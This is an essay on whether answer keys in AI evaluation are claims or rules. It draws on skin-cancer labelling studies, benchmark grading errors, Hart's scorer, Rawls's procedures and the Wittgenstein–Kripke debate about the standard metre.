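# Ground-truth labels in AI evaluation: their epistemic status and when disagreement counts as error

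## What ground-truth labels are and where they come from

In artificial intelligence, "ground truth" means labels that people treat as true, whether or not they are true. Developers train systems on these labels and test systems by comparing their outputs with the labels. A label might be "cat" for a photograph, "offensive" for a comment, or a number for a physics problem.

A test has only a few working parts. An item is one question, image, text or task, together with whatever someone needs in order to answer it. A label is the answer or category that goes with the item, and the answer key is the stored set of labels for the whole test. The people (or models) who assign labels are annotators. If a label comes from experts, or from someone who settled a dispute between annotators, and others then treat it as correct for checking further work, it is a gold label. The system under test produces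 an output for each item, and a grader, which may be a short program, another model or a person, decides whether the output matches the key. The score sums up those decisions. The commonest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the two match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[\,o_i = k_i\,]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $o_i$ is the system's output on item $i$, $k_i$ is the label in the key, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The formula represents the thing in the photograph only through $k_i$, so a new key can change the score even if the system's outputs stay the same.

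### One photograph, three answer keys

A magnified photograph of a dark spot on someone's skin might show a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). There are at least three ways to label the photograph. A doctor can remove tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope (a biopsy). A panel of dermatologists can look at the photograph and vote, or a crowd of people without medical training can do the same.

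Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, compared the first two routes on the same photographs. They took 804 images of biopsied lesions, half of them melanomas, and collected diagnoses from dermatologists at nine German university hospitals, about 21 per image. The majority voted "nevus" for 141 of the 402 melanomas and "melanoma" for 136 of the 402 nevi. So the two keys differ on 277 images, about a third of the set. The team then trained neural networks on each set of labels and scored them against each key, with 384 of the images as test items:

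| Labels used in training | Accuracy against the biopsy key | Accuracy against the dermatologists' key |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 73.8% | 64.5% |
| Dermatologists' majority | 64.2% | 75.0% |

A developer with the biopsy-trained network could report a score of 74% or 65% on the same photographs, depending on the answer key. Which network scores higher also depends on the key, and the gap is about ten points either way.

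The two keys agree on 250 of the 384 test images and differ on 134. Because there are only two possible answers, any output on one of those 134 images is correct under one key and wrong under the other. The nine-point gap is about 36 images, so the biopsy-trained network's answers must have matched the biopsy on roughly 85 of the 134 and the dermatologists on the other 49, averaged over repeated runs.

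Crowdsourcing gives a third answer key. In *Factors related to the performance of laypersons diagnosing pigmented skin cancer*, Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues (2023) showed 240 biopsied lesions, again half of them melanomas, to 137 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers marked each lesion as harmless or suspicious. On average, 51.3% of the workers classified a given lesion correctly, barely better than chance, though the figure ranged from 9% to 96% across lesions. A majority vote among these workers would probably match the biopsy on slightly more than half of the lesions, say 52%.

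Hekler and colleagues had no crowd key, so the third score is an estimate. If the crowd's mistakes were unrelated to the network's, a network that matches the biopsy 73.8% of the time would score about 51% against a crowd key (0.52 × 0.738 + 0.48 × 0.262). The same calculation gives 57% for the dermatologists' key, but the observed score was 64.5% because the network and the dermatologists tended to make mistakes on the same images. A crowd key might therefore give a few points more than 51%, but probably still the lowest score of the three.

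A different crowd would produce a different answer key. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) ran an online diagnosis game with seven possible answers. The pooled votes of eight "nonexperts" matched the stored label on 68.5% of images, about the same as the 68.4% for single experts. But "nonexpert" meant anyone with less than about ten years of experience with the magnifying instrument, and 44% of the people who registered were board-certified dermatologists.

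Panels also differ in how they combine their members' judgments. In the 2019 paper *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, three dermatologists each ranked up to three diagnoses per case, and the developers added up the votes weighted by rank, which can give a different result from a plain majority vote.

For melanoma, it seems mostly fair to treat the biopsy key as the real one and the others as approximations, and Hekler and colleagues recommend biopsy labels for training. But a biopsy label is also somebody's judgement, made about tissue instead of a photograph. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues sent digitised slides of 792 suspicious lesions to eight experienced pathologists, who classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, nevus or other.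 All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. On 72 lesions no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced of the eight decided alone. The panel's final label differed from the hospital pathologist's in 14.9% of cases, including 11 in which the eight were unanimous. These figures do not show that the hospitals were wrong each time, because four categories leave more room for disagreement than two and the panel worked without the special stains that hospitals can order.

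The way labels are obtained also affects which photographs can enter the test. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, built a test set in which every lesion had a biopsy. They noted that it contained an unusually large share of ambiguous lesions, because doctors seldom biopsy a spot that looks harmless. Labelling by a panel can also affect which cases are included. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 716 cases that three dermatologists had labelled. The researchers kept only the 78 cases for which all three had found the photographs usable and the released data showed which diagnoses belonged together. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the usable cases the researchers excluded.

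Many public datasets mix these routes. Only 53% of the images in HAM10000, a widely used skin lesion dataset, have biopsy confirmation, according to *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*. The other labels come from follow-up examinations or expert consensus.

### Origin of the term

In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) traces the phrase "ground truth" to a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. The earliest examples Woodhouse found are documents on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964, in the CIA's archive, followed by a civilian conference paper in 1965. Ground truth in this sense was what somebody recorded by going to the place in the aerial image. The ground truth requested in one of the 1964 documents included hourly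 weather reports from the day before the flight and an analysis of all exposed materials in the target area.

Remote-sensing researchers used such observations both to train and to check image-classification software, which is probably how the term reached machine learning. In that field, it came to mean any data that people consider accurate and use to calibrate a model or algorithm. Woodhouse counted about 22,300 articles in computer science and engineering that had used the term by 2021, compared with about 6,100 in remote sensing. The term also stopped implying a visit to the site. Hekler's dermatologists, for example, looked at the same photographs that the network received.

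As early as 1972, Roger Hoffer proposed in a NASA report that "ground truth" be called "surface observations" instead, because errors in data collection sometimes made it false. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) notes that analysts of satellite images still usually assume their reference data are perfect, that this is rarely true, and that errors in the data can make a classifier's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

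### Sources of labels

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, and they describe four sources of labels: measurement, experts, crowds and synthetic data. Recorded outcomes, executable tests and formal proofs are three other main sources.

- Direct measurement. Planetary scientists who catalogued recent craters on Mars labelled a crater "fresh" if one image showed the ground without it and a later image showed it there. A new crater with no earlier image of the spot would miss out on the label.
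- Expert judgement. Neurologists spent hours painting regions by hand onto slices of brain scans, and developers then treated the painted regions as correct.
- Crowd judgement. For ImageNet, a large image collection that drove much of the progress in image recognition, about 49,000 paid workers from 167 countries confirmed whether a picture contained a named thing. The makers kept an image if enough workers agreed.
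- Recorded outcomes. Some of the benign labels in HAM10000 rest on waiting: doctors photographed the mole again at later visits. Forecasting questions get their labels in a similar way, once the election or the harvest is over.
- Executable tests. In many programming benchmarks the grader runs the system's code on a set of inputs and checks the results. The key is then a procedure, and any code that passes counts as correct, including code nobody had thought of.
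- Formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. It settles whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Whether that statement expresses the theorem people had in mind is left to a human reader.
- Labels fixed by how the data were generated. Researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test whether networks and people could find them. The researchers know where each nodule is because they put it there.

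That last source is the most reliable for the position of the nodule. But a system that finds artificial nodules may still miss real ones, even if the position of every artificial nodule is known with certainty.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory has a standard name for the worry about the nodules. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling is a kind of measurement and that its designers should treat it as one. The designers start from a construct, the property that the labels should capture, such as the offensiveness of a comment or skill in physics. They turn the construct into instructions, which annotators apply to items. The results can be judged separately on reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the measurement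 captures the construct.

A well-known mushroom dataset, which Högberg and her co-authors discuss, has labels that are reliable without being valid. It lists the physical characteristics of mushrooms and labels each one edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility are labeled "poisonous". Anyone who applies this rule to the same book will get the same labels, so they are about as reliable as labels can be. But they are not valid labels of toxicity for the unknown cases. Some of those mushrooms may be harmless, and a model that classified one as edible would be marked wrong for an answer that may be correct. Later users cannot correct this from the dataset alone, because it does not record which mushrooms were unknown. If the construct is instead "not known to be safe to eat", the same labels are valid.

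The dermatologists' key has a milder version of the problem. The network trained on their votes matched those votes on 75% of the test images but matched the biopsies on only 64%. The network could not have learned purely random errors, so at least some of the dermatologists' errors probably follow a pattern visible in the photographs, and other dermatologists might well repeat them. Harvey and colleagues warn against taking agreement between annotators as evidence of validity because people can share a misunderstanding.

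The question "melanoma or nevus?" can be about what the tissue is or about what a careful doctor would conclude from the picture. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with more than twenty years of experience, to diagnose 270 images of skin lesions. Their diagnoses matched the stored labels on 66.2% of the images that all the team's networks had classified correctly, and on 29.6% of the images that all the networks had got wrong. Nearly all the labels that the researchers could trace for the hard images came from tissue examination, so they doubt that wrong labels explain the result. Some of the photographs were blurred, and others may not show what was visible under the microscope. A label can then be right about the tissue but a poor guide to what anyone could tell from the image.

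On about 85 of the test images in Hekler's study, the biopsy-trained network gave an answer that matched the biopsy but not the dermatologists' majority vote. These answers are errors if the majority vote is used as the ground truth, but correct if the biopsy is. Choosing between the two requires deciding what gives a label its authority and what follows when someone or something disagrees with it.

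## Is an answer key a claim or a rule?

Suppose an answer key lists "melanoma" for a photograph of a spot on someone's skin. That entry could be a claim that the spot is a melanoma, in which case it is false if the spot is something else. Or it could be a rule that "melanoma" counts as the correct answer for this photograph in this test. A rule can't be false, because it doesn't describe anything, but it can be unwise, perhaps because it rewards systems that would do badly in a clinic.

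As before, $k_i$ is the label for item $i$ and $o_i$ is the system's output. To state the difference exactly, let $t_i$ be the right answer to the item, if it has one independent of the key.

- Claim reading: the output is correct when $o_i = t_i$, and the label is true when $k_i = t_i$.
- Rule reading: the output is correct when $o_i = k_i$, and there is no $t_i$ for the label to miss.

An output that differs from the label is always wrong if the answer key is a rule. If the key is a claim, either the output or the label might be wrong, and both might be if there are more than two possible answers.

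The accuracy formula does not contain $t_i$, so the score is the same on either reading, but the conclusions it supports differ. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score alone measures, at best, performance relative to one dataset and one concrete learning problem, and that wider conclusions need further assumptions. On either reading, we can say that the network matched the key on 74% of the photographs. We can conclude that it diagnoses 74% of such lesions correctly only if the labels are claims and nearly all of them are true.

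Some researchers define ground truth in a way that comes close to treating it as a rule. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a usage in which ground truth is whatever the labelers label. One motive is modesty. For instance, researchers who study automated Twitter accounts have admitted that nobody outside the company can say with certainty how many there are. But that seems to be a reason to doubt the labels, not to stop treating them as claims. If an automated account is labeled "human", the label is false even if no outsider can ever find out.

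### Direction of fit

The usual illustration of the difference comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain exactly the same words. Suppose both lists include "butter" but the basket holds margarine. According to Michael Thompson's article on Anscombe in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the shopper corrects the mismatch by changing what is in the basket, and the detective corrects it by changing his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Anscombe herself distinguished mistakes in performance, such as the shopper's, from mistakes in judgement, such as the detective's, and according to Frost (2012) people usually explain that distinction through direction of fit.

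A shopping list can be bad without containing anything false. If the list includes shrimp and a guest is allergic to it, whoever wrote the list should have left it off, but the shopper who buys shrimp has made no mistake in following the list.

An answer key usually starts as a claim and is then used as a rule. Its makers write it as a record of what is in the photographs, and a grader then counts any mismatch against the system. This is convenient as long as the record is accurate. If it is not, the grader is judging outputs against labels that should have been corrected.

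### Hart's scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how a decision can be both binding and mistaken. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he answered people who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is by comparing the courts to the scorer in a game.

Hart describes a game whose players first apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are "though final, not infallible". If the scorer is drunk or makes an honest mistake and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts. The ruling is still a mistake, because the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer's duty is to apply it.

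He contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. This scorer cannot be wrong, because there is no correct score apart from the scorer's ruling. It is a different game from cricket, even if the two scoresheets look alike.

A cricket player who says "that was a run" is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer. In scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, a player who calls out a score can only be predicting the scorer. The same distinction applies to a system taking a test. If the answer key is a set of claims, the system can answer the question about the lesion correctly and still be marked wrong. If the key works like scorer's discretion, the system's only task is to predict the key. A developer who trains a network on dermatologists' votes and scores it against more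 of their votes has measured how well it predicts votes, whatever the benchmark is called.

In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark built from Taiwanese examinations and everyday knowledge. Its stated scoring rule required a system to put its chosen letter in a marked box and counted any answer without a readable box as wrong. For six weeks, however, the grading program behind the public leaderboard looked for a letter elsewhere in the text whenever the box was missing. One model that used the box on 6% of examination questions ranked two places above a model that used it on 95%. When the team switched to the stated rule in October 2026, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The old scores had been official until then, and the team could call them wrong only because it had a scoring rule separate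 from the program's behavior.

Hart thought a game can survive some plainly wrong rulings, but not any number of them. If they become frequent and the players keep accepting them, the players have switched from cricket to a different game, "scorer's discretion". He gave no threshold. Audits have found wrong keys in many well-known AI tests, so how many errors a test can survive is a practical question. If half the labels in a physics test were wrong and people kept using it to rank systems, it would be hard to call it a test of physics.

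Hart also accepted that the scorer sometimes has to choose. A scoring rule has a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, which he called its open texture. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, describes a related distinction drawn by Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has what Dworkin called weak discretion, because he has to use judgement but can still pick the wrong men. If he is ordered to pick any five men, he has strong discretion, because no choice would be wrong. Annotators told to "mark every comment that contains a threat" have weak discretion. If they were told to "sort these comments into groups any way you like", they would have strong discretion, and no grouping would be an error.

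### A right answer apart from the procedure

All this depends on there being a scoring rule separate from the scorer's rulings or, for a test, a $t_i$ separate from $k_i$. We can check this using the political philosopher John Rawls's way of sorting procedures. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks whether there is a standard for the right outcome that is defined independently of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

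Rawls calls it perfect procedural justice when people share a cake and the one who cuts it takes the last piece. The standard is an equal division, and the cutter's self-interest secures it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the crime, but no set of rules always ensures this, and a court can convict an innocent person without breaking any rules. Gambling is pure procedural justice. No distribution of the money is right in advance, and whatever distribution results from a series of fair bets is fair because the bets were fair.

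Rawls adds that a pure procedure gives its result authority only if someone actually carries it out. A distribution of money is not fair just because fair bets could have produced it. Likewise, if a rating has authority only because certain people gave it, even a good guess by a model at what they would have said lacks that authority. The bets must also be voluntary and free of cheating. So the result of a pure procedure cannot be false, but it can be void, for example if annotators clicked through the items without reading them.

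### Four labels

Suppose an answer key lists 114 as the answer to 48 + 76. The right answer is 124 whatever the key-maker enters, and anyone who adds column by column without a mistake will get it. The label is a false claim. A system that outputs 124 loses the mark, and that ruling is final even though it is wrong.

A company bans threats of violence, and a moderator labels the post "touch my lunch again and I'll kill you" as a violation. The policy is a rule the company chose, so critics can call it too strict but not false. The label is a claim about what the policy requires for this post, and it could be wrong because the moderator may have overlooked an exception for obvious jokes. Moderation is therefore an imperfect procedure, like the trial. The company can give a review team the final decision, but the team can still be wrong. If the policy has no provision for jokes, the post may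 fall within its open texture, and the label is then closer to a small addition to the policy than to a finding about the post.

Five people rate a comment, three choose "offensive", and "offensive" goes into the answer key. The kind of label this is depends on what its makers wanted it to record.

The label "offensive" can be read as a report that three of these five people chose it, which is an ordinary factual claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the same point about reports of moral judgements. People who disagree about whether moral judgements can be true still agree that whether someone said "torture is wrong" is a matter of fact. The label can also be read as an estimate of what most people in a population would choose, and that estimate can easily be false. If 40% of the population would choose "offensive", a random panel of five has a majority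 for "offensive" about 32% of the time. But the dataset's makers may mean only that this panel's majority decides the matter for this dataset. No standard outside the procedure then determines the right label, so the label can be void if the procedure wasn't followed, but it can't be false.

Philosophers disagree on whether there is a fact, apart from anyone's vote, about whether the comment is offensive. Readers often have to use the guidelines to work out what the makers wanted. The guidelines may ask annotators to apply a definition or to give their own reaction.

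**An official examination key.** The examination half of OpenTWBench comes from fifteen years of national examinations, and Taiwan's Ministry of Examination published the keys. The ministry reuses questions, so Huang and colleagues could compare the official answers across 31,312 groups of repeated questions. Their program flagged 27 disagreements. Fourteen came from questions about pictures missing from the extracted text, nine from spacing or punctuation, one from a revised set of options, and one from a question about a patient whose description was elsewhere. In the other two, the same self-contained question had different official answers in different years:

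- What share of the cargo weight should go in the lower hold of a ship with two layers of holds, to give it suitable stability? The key has 1/3 in 2012 and 2/3 in 2014.
- What does the output signal of a magnetic pulse sensor look like? The key has a sine wave in 2013 and a square wave in 2014.

If an answer key is a rule, the two keys don't conflict, because each applied only to its own examination. If a key is a claim, at least one of the cargo answers is false, unless the stowage rule in the question changed between the two examinations, and Huang and colleagues mention no such change. More weight low in the hull generally makes a ship more stable, so 2/3 looks more likely to be right. The sensor question may be flawed and have no single right answer, because some magnetic sensors produce something like a sine wave and others a square wave.

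Two conflicts in 31,312 groups is very few, but the ministry may have copied the old answer with the old question. Agreement between years would then be weak evidence that the answers are true.

The ministry acts as if its answer keys can be wrong. Huang and colleagues left out 5,430 items that it had officially voided, which in Taiwan means giving candidates the marks. Examiners who void a question admit that something was wrong with it. The benchmark's makers also removed all 27 flagged groups. They would have had little reason to do so if each key were only a rule for its own year.

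TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, includes the same chemistry question about counting polymers twice, with the answer 5 in one place and 7 in the other. A system must give two different answers to the same question to be marked correct both times.

### Does "constructed" mean "not objectively true"?

The title of the 2026 paper by Högberg and colleagues ends with the words "not an Objective Truth", and they apply this to every ground truth, including direct measurements. If they are right, the claim reading is in trouble everywhere. Their argument goes roughly like this:

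1. To make a ground truth, people have to decide where and when to observe, which features to record, who defines the categories and who assigns them.
2. Other decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.
3. The decisions call for interpretation, and they depend on the people, instruments and circumstances involved.
4. So the process is "contingent, and therefore subjective", and its results are not neutral, objective facts.

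The support for the first three steps is good. The evidence for the second comes from a team that labelled the surface of Mars with 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy from its model, then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader classes and got 92%. The evidence for the third comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s had little capacity, and classifiers trained on the small images cannot handle the originals.

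The argument has a gap at the fourth step. The step follows if "subjective" means that people had to make choices, but then it adds little to the first premise. It does not follow if "subjective" means that whether a label is right depends on somebody's opinion. A cartographer chooses the scale, the symbols and what to leave out, but the map is still wrong if it shows a river on the wrong side of a town.

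On the Mars example, Högberg and colleagues write that nobody can say which of the two sets of classes is right without knowing what the classes are for, and this seems correct. Choosing a set of classes is like writing a rule. But once a team has chosen, whether a patch of ground belongs in a given class depends on the ground, at least in clear cases. Labels from the two sets also need not conflict, just as "sparrow" and "bird" don't, whereas the two cargo answers do. Premise 2 covers both kinds of difference, but only conflict casts doubt on whether a label is true.

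Högberg and colleagues also rely on the distinction themselves. They write that some "genuinely fresh impacts" in the crater catalogue were probably labelled "not fresh" because no earlier image existed. If a label's construction alone could make it right or wrong, the cataloguers could not have missed any genuinely fresh craters. Their choices explain how such labels came to be false in the ordinary sense of "fresh", and labels that can be false in this sense can also be true in it.

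The conclusion is more plausible for some labels, such as the offensiveness rating, because offensiveness may itself depend on people's reactions. The mere fact that someone had to collect the ratings does not make it more plausible.

Högberg and colleagues discuss four alternative views. The first is that datasets are the best representations of natural facts and so are not constructed. They reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. This rebuts the claim that datasets are not constructed, but leaves open whether a constructed dataset can represent facts well. The second view treats the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that records neutrally. They reply that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks experts are infallible, but inaccurate thermometers also disagree,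 and there is still a temperature to measure. The third view is that more data, or more kinds of data, would stop the ground truth from depending on such choices, and they think nothing can. The fourth is that documenting all these choices is too much work, and they reply that the work is necessary. None of the four is quite the objection that a constructed label may also be objectively true.

The objection doesn't undermine their practical advice that dataset makers should record their choices, build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. Someone who thinks most labels are claims has at least as much reason to support this advice, since false labels are harder to find when the choices behind them are undocumented.

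Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes a parallel argument about plasma cells, the white blood cells that doctors count in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The steps are these:

1. Plasma cells vary continuously from normal to highly abnormal.
2. Experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently, often enough to change some diagnoses.
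3. They learn to classify within a professional community, whose shared standard nobody has fully written down. (Gitau takes this from the physician Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 about "thought collectives".)
4. So when two haematologists disagree about a cell, neither is simply wrong.
5. So correctness is coherence with a professional standard, and not correspondence with a reality independent of minds.

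The first three steps support the fourth for borderline cells but not for every cell, since a continuum can have clear cases at both ends. The fifth step then mistakenly extends a conclusion about borderline cells to correctness in general. Hart found the same mistake in people who noticed the open texture of rules and concluded that there were no rules. Gitau also warns that a model may have learned only an "approximation of diagnostic truth", which presupposes that there is a truth to approximate.

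Even if the fifth step were right, an answer key could still contain errors, because a tired haematologist can misjudge whether a cell meets the profession's standard.

### Correction or amendment?

The same medical case suggests a practical test for any label. Gitau cites the World Health Organization's requirement of at least 10% clonal plasma cells for a myeloma diagnosis. Suppose a pathologist counts 52 such cells among 500, or 10.4%, and labels the case "meets the threshold". A colleague then shows that five of them were another kind of cell, which leaves 47, or 9.4%, and the pathologist changes the label. This is a correction, because the label was wrong from the start. Suppose instead that the count of 52 stands and the organisation raises the threshold to 12%. The case loses its label again, but this change is an amendment, because nobody had miscounted.

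Whether a label is a claim or a rule depends on whether changing it would be a correction or an amendment. A change is usually a correction if it is based on evidence about the item, and an amendment if it is made for reasons of purpose, fairness or convenience. After a correction, the old scores should be recomputed because they were inaccurate, but after an amendment they remain accurate results of the old test.

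| Label | Correction | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 48 + 76 = 114 | The key-maker replaces 114 with 124 | The test's makers now want the answer in words |
| Post violates the policy on threats | A reviewer notices that the policy exempts obvious jokes | The company adds an exemption for jokes |
| Comment is offensive, by three votes to two | Someone finds that one vote went into the wrong column | The makers now require four votes out of five |
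| Lower hold: 1/3 of the cargo | The examiners find that the stowage rule was 2/3 all along | The profession changes its stowage rule, and later papers follow |

An old result can stand even after the label behind it is corrected. Hart notes that when a legislature overrides a court's mistaken decision, it concedes that the decision was valid, though not that it was correct. Similarly, a candidate who chose 2/3 in 2012 may never get the mark back, even if every examiner now agrees with that answer.

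The test requires knowing what the label was for. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares two ways to label an AI system's answer as a hallucination, which roughly means that the system made something up. The first method counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains even one claim that a reference text does not support. The second does so only if a claim contradicts the reference or is factually untrue. Suppose the reference gives the height of the Eiffel Tower and the answer adds, correctly, that it opened in 1889. The addition makes the answer a hallucination under the first method but not under the second. Removing the label "hallucination" is a correction if annotators were supposed to find factual errors and used support in the reference as a shortcut, but an amendment if the benchmark's makers wanted answers that keep to the reference and later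 changed their minds.

Some changes to an answer key neither correct a false claim nor change a rule. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, though the old label was true when someone wrote it. Adding a date to the question removes the problem. The case is harder when people use a label or object to define a word, as they once used a metal bar to define the metre. If someone had filed a little off the end of that bar, it is not obvious that its recorded length of one metre would have needed correcting.

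## The standard metre: can a standard be wrong about itself?

From 1799 to 1960, the length of a metal bar in France defined the metre. The first bar was platinum and was kept in Paris. A platinum-iridium bar in nearby Sèvres replaced it in 1889. People checked whether a rod was a metre long by comparing it with the bar, a copy of the bar, or a copy of a copy. In §50 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that there is one thing of which we can state neither that it is one metre long nor that it is not, and that it is the standard metre in Paris. He added that this gives the bar no remarkable property and merely reflects its "peculiar role" when people measure things in metres.

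People who treat an answer key as the standard of correctness can argue similarly. If "correct" means "matches the key", it seems nobody can call the key itself correct or incorrect.

### Wittgenstein's argument

Wittgenstein made the remark about the bar as an analogy while discussing an old idea, which he had once held himself, that language rests on simple elements that we can name but cannot say exist or do not exist. In a second analogy, people keep a colour sample sealed in Paris and define "sepia" as the colour of that sample. He wrote that it then makes no sense to say that the sample is sepia or that it is not. When people use the sample to describe other things, they are not describing the sample.

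We can set out the argument about the bar in five steps:

1. To say that something is $x$ metres long is to say that it is $x$ times as long as the bar.
2. So a statement of length in metres reports a comparison between two objects, and the comparison could have had a different result.
3. Nobody can compare the bar with itself. There is no second object to lay alongside it, and only one result would be possible.
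4. So "the bar is one metre long" does not report a comparison, and neither does "the bar is not one metre long".
5. So neither sentence states anything within the practice of measuring in metres.

The last step is the least secure. Someone could accept the first premise and conclude that the bar is trivially one metre long, since everything is one times as long as itself. *Systems of Measurement* (2005) even attributes to Wittgenstein the view that the sentence is a necessary truth, which is different from the view that it states nothing. Mácha (2024) defends the last step in *Who Is Afraid of Truth Gaps* by distinguishing sentences that report measurements from sentences that set up the terms for reporting them. A sentence about the standard that is presented as a report mixes the two, and on Wittgenstein's view the result is nonsense. The negation of nonsense is also nonsense, which would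 explain why he rejected both sentences about the bar.

Scholars also disagree on whether Wittgenstein accepted the argument. Most think he did, but Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, thinks Wittgenstein used the claim about the bar as an illustration without endorsing it. The *Investigations* never mentions the metre again, and the next remark tells philosophers to look closely at the details of what people do, which Wittgenstein did not do for the metre. Müller found one place where Wittgenstein does seem to assert something like the claim, in students' notes of a lecture. Müller's case is respectable but not decisive, because Wittgenstein follows the claim by explaining what it does and does not ascribe to the bar, and writers do not usually do that for claims they are not committed to.

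### Kripke's reply

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, thought that Wittgenstein must be wrong. If the stick is 39.37 inches long, he asked, why isn't it one metre long?

Mácha answers that while a bar is being measured in inches, it is an ordinary rod and isn't serving as the standard. And if the inch and the metre have independent standards, the only way to learn that a metre is 39.37 inches is to measure the bar in inches, so the conversion rate can't serve as separate evidence that the bar is a metre long.

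Kripke's main argument, which does not depend on inches, starts from two things a definition can do. It can give the meaning of an expression by making it a synonym for another, or it can merely fix the reference by using a description to pick out what the expression will name from then on. For example, someone might introduce "Hesperus" as the name of the heavenly body in a certain position in the evening sky. If a comet had knocked that body off course long ago, it would still have been Hesperus, because the position was only used to pick it out.

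Kripke treats the metre in the same way:

1. At a time $t_0$, someone stipulates that "one metre" is to name the length that stick S has at $t_0$.
2. "One metre" then names that same length even when people talk about imaginary situations. Kripke calls such an expression a rigid designator. "The length of S at $t_0$" is not one. In a situation in which someone had heated S beforehand, it would pick out a greater length.
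3. So S might not have been one metre long at $t_0$. The sentence "S is one metre long at $t_0$" is contingent, meaning that it is true but could have been false.
4. The person who made the stipulation knows without any investigation that the sentence is true, so that person knows it a priori.
5. So some truths are both contingent and a priori.

The conclusion surprised many philosophers, who had assumed that anything we can know without evidence, such as a truth of arithmetic, could not have been otherwise. But the third step matters more for the question of standards. If it is right, being one metre long is an ordinary property that the bar happened to have, and statements about a standard can be true or false, like statements about anything else.

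Kripke himself had a doubt about the fourth step. *Naming and Non-necessity* (Salmon, 2020) quotes a footnote in which he asked whether a person could learn a new fact about the world merely by setting up a system of measurement. He thought it plausible that in some sense the person could not.

### What does the person who defines the metre know?

Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, turns that doubt into an objection. He agrees that the sentence is true and contingent but denies that anyone knows it a priori. He names the length of S "Leonard". Knowing what the sentence expresses means knowing, of Leonard, that S is exactly that long.

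Suppose the woman who introduces the word "metre" has heard of S but never seen it, and imagines it is about an inch long. She can still stipulate that "one metre" names whatever length S has, and she then knows that the sentence "S is one metre long" is true. But she does not know, of the length S actually has, that S has that length. To know that, she would have to look at S or hear from someone who had. Knowing that a sentence is true is different from knowing the fact it expresses. Salmon illustrates this with a French speaker who knows no English and could not work out by reason alone that "Snow is white" is true in English if and only if snow is white.

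In lectures at Notre Dame in 1986, Kripke tried to repair the example with a new sentence, roughly this: if I seem to see a stick about a yard long in front of me, and I am under no illusion, then the stick in front of me is one metre long. He put the experience in the if-clause so that it would no longer have to justify the whole sentence. Salmon replies by imagining a blindfolded woman who can't see S but knows another stick that happens to be exactly as long, so she can think about the length in question. Without looking, she could only guess that a stick seen in front of her would have that length.

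This seems right for a stick nobody has looked at. If she is looking at S when she makes the stipulation, Salmon concedes that the answer depends on what "a priori" means and may be partly verbal. Either way, her stipulation determines what the word refers to but not how long the stick is. Similarly, the makers of a test can stipulate that "correct" means "matches our key" without learning anything about the lesions in their photographs.

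Salmon also found a puzzle that lends Wittgenstein some support. A caveman picks up a stick, calls its length one metre and marks fractions on it, making the only ruler on Earth. He then measures his spear. Apparently he knows the spear's length only if he knows the stick's length, but he can't have measured the stick, because he has nothing to measure it against. If he knows the stick's length by looking, then it is the only object whose exact length he can learn that way, merely because he happened to pick it up. If he doesn't know the stick's length, he doesn't know how long anything is.

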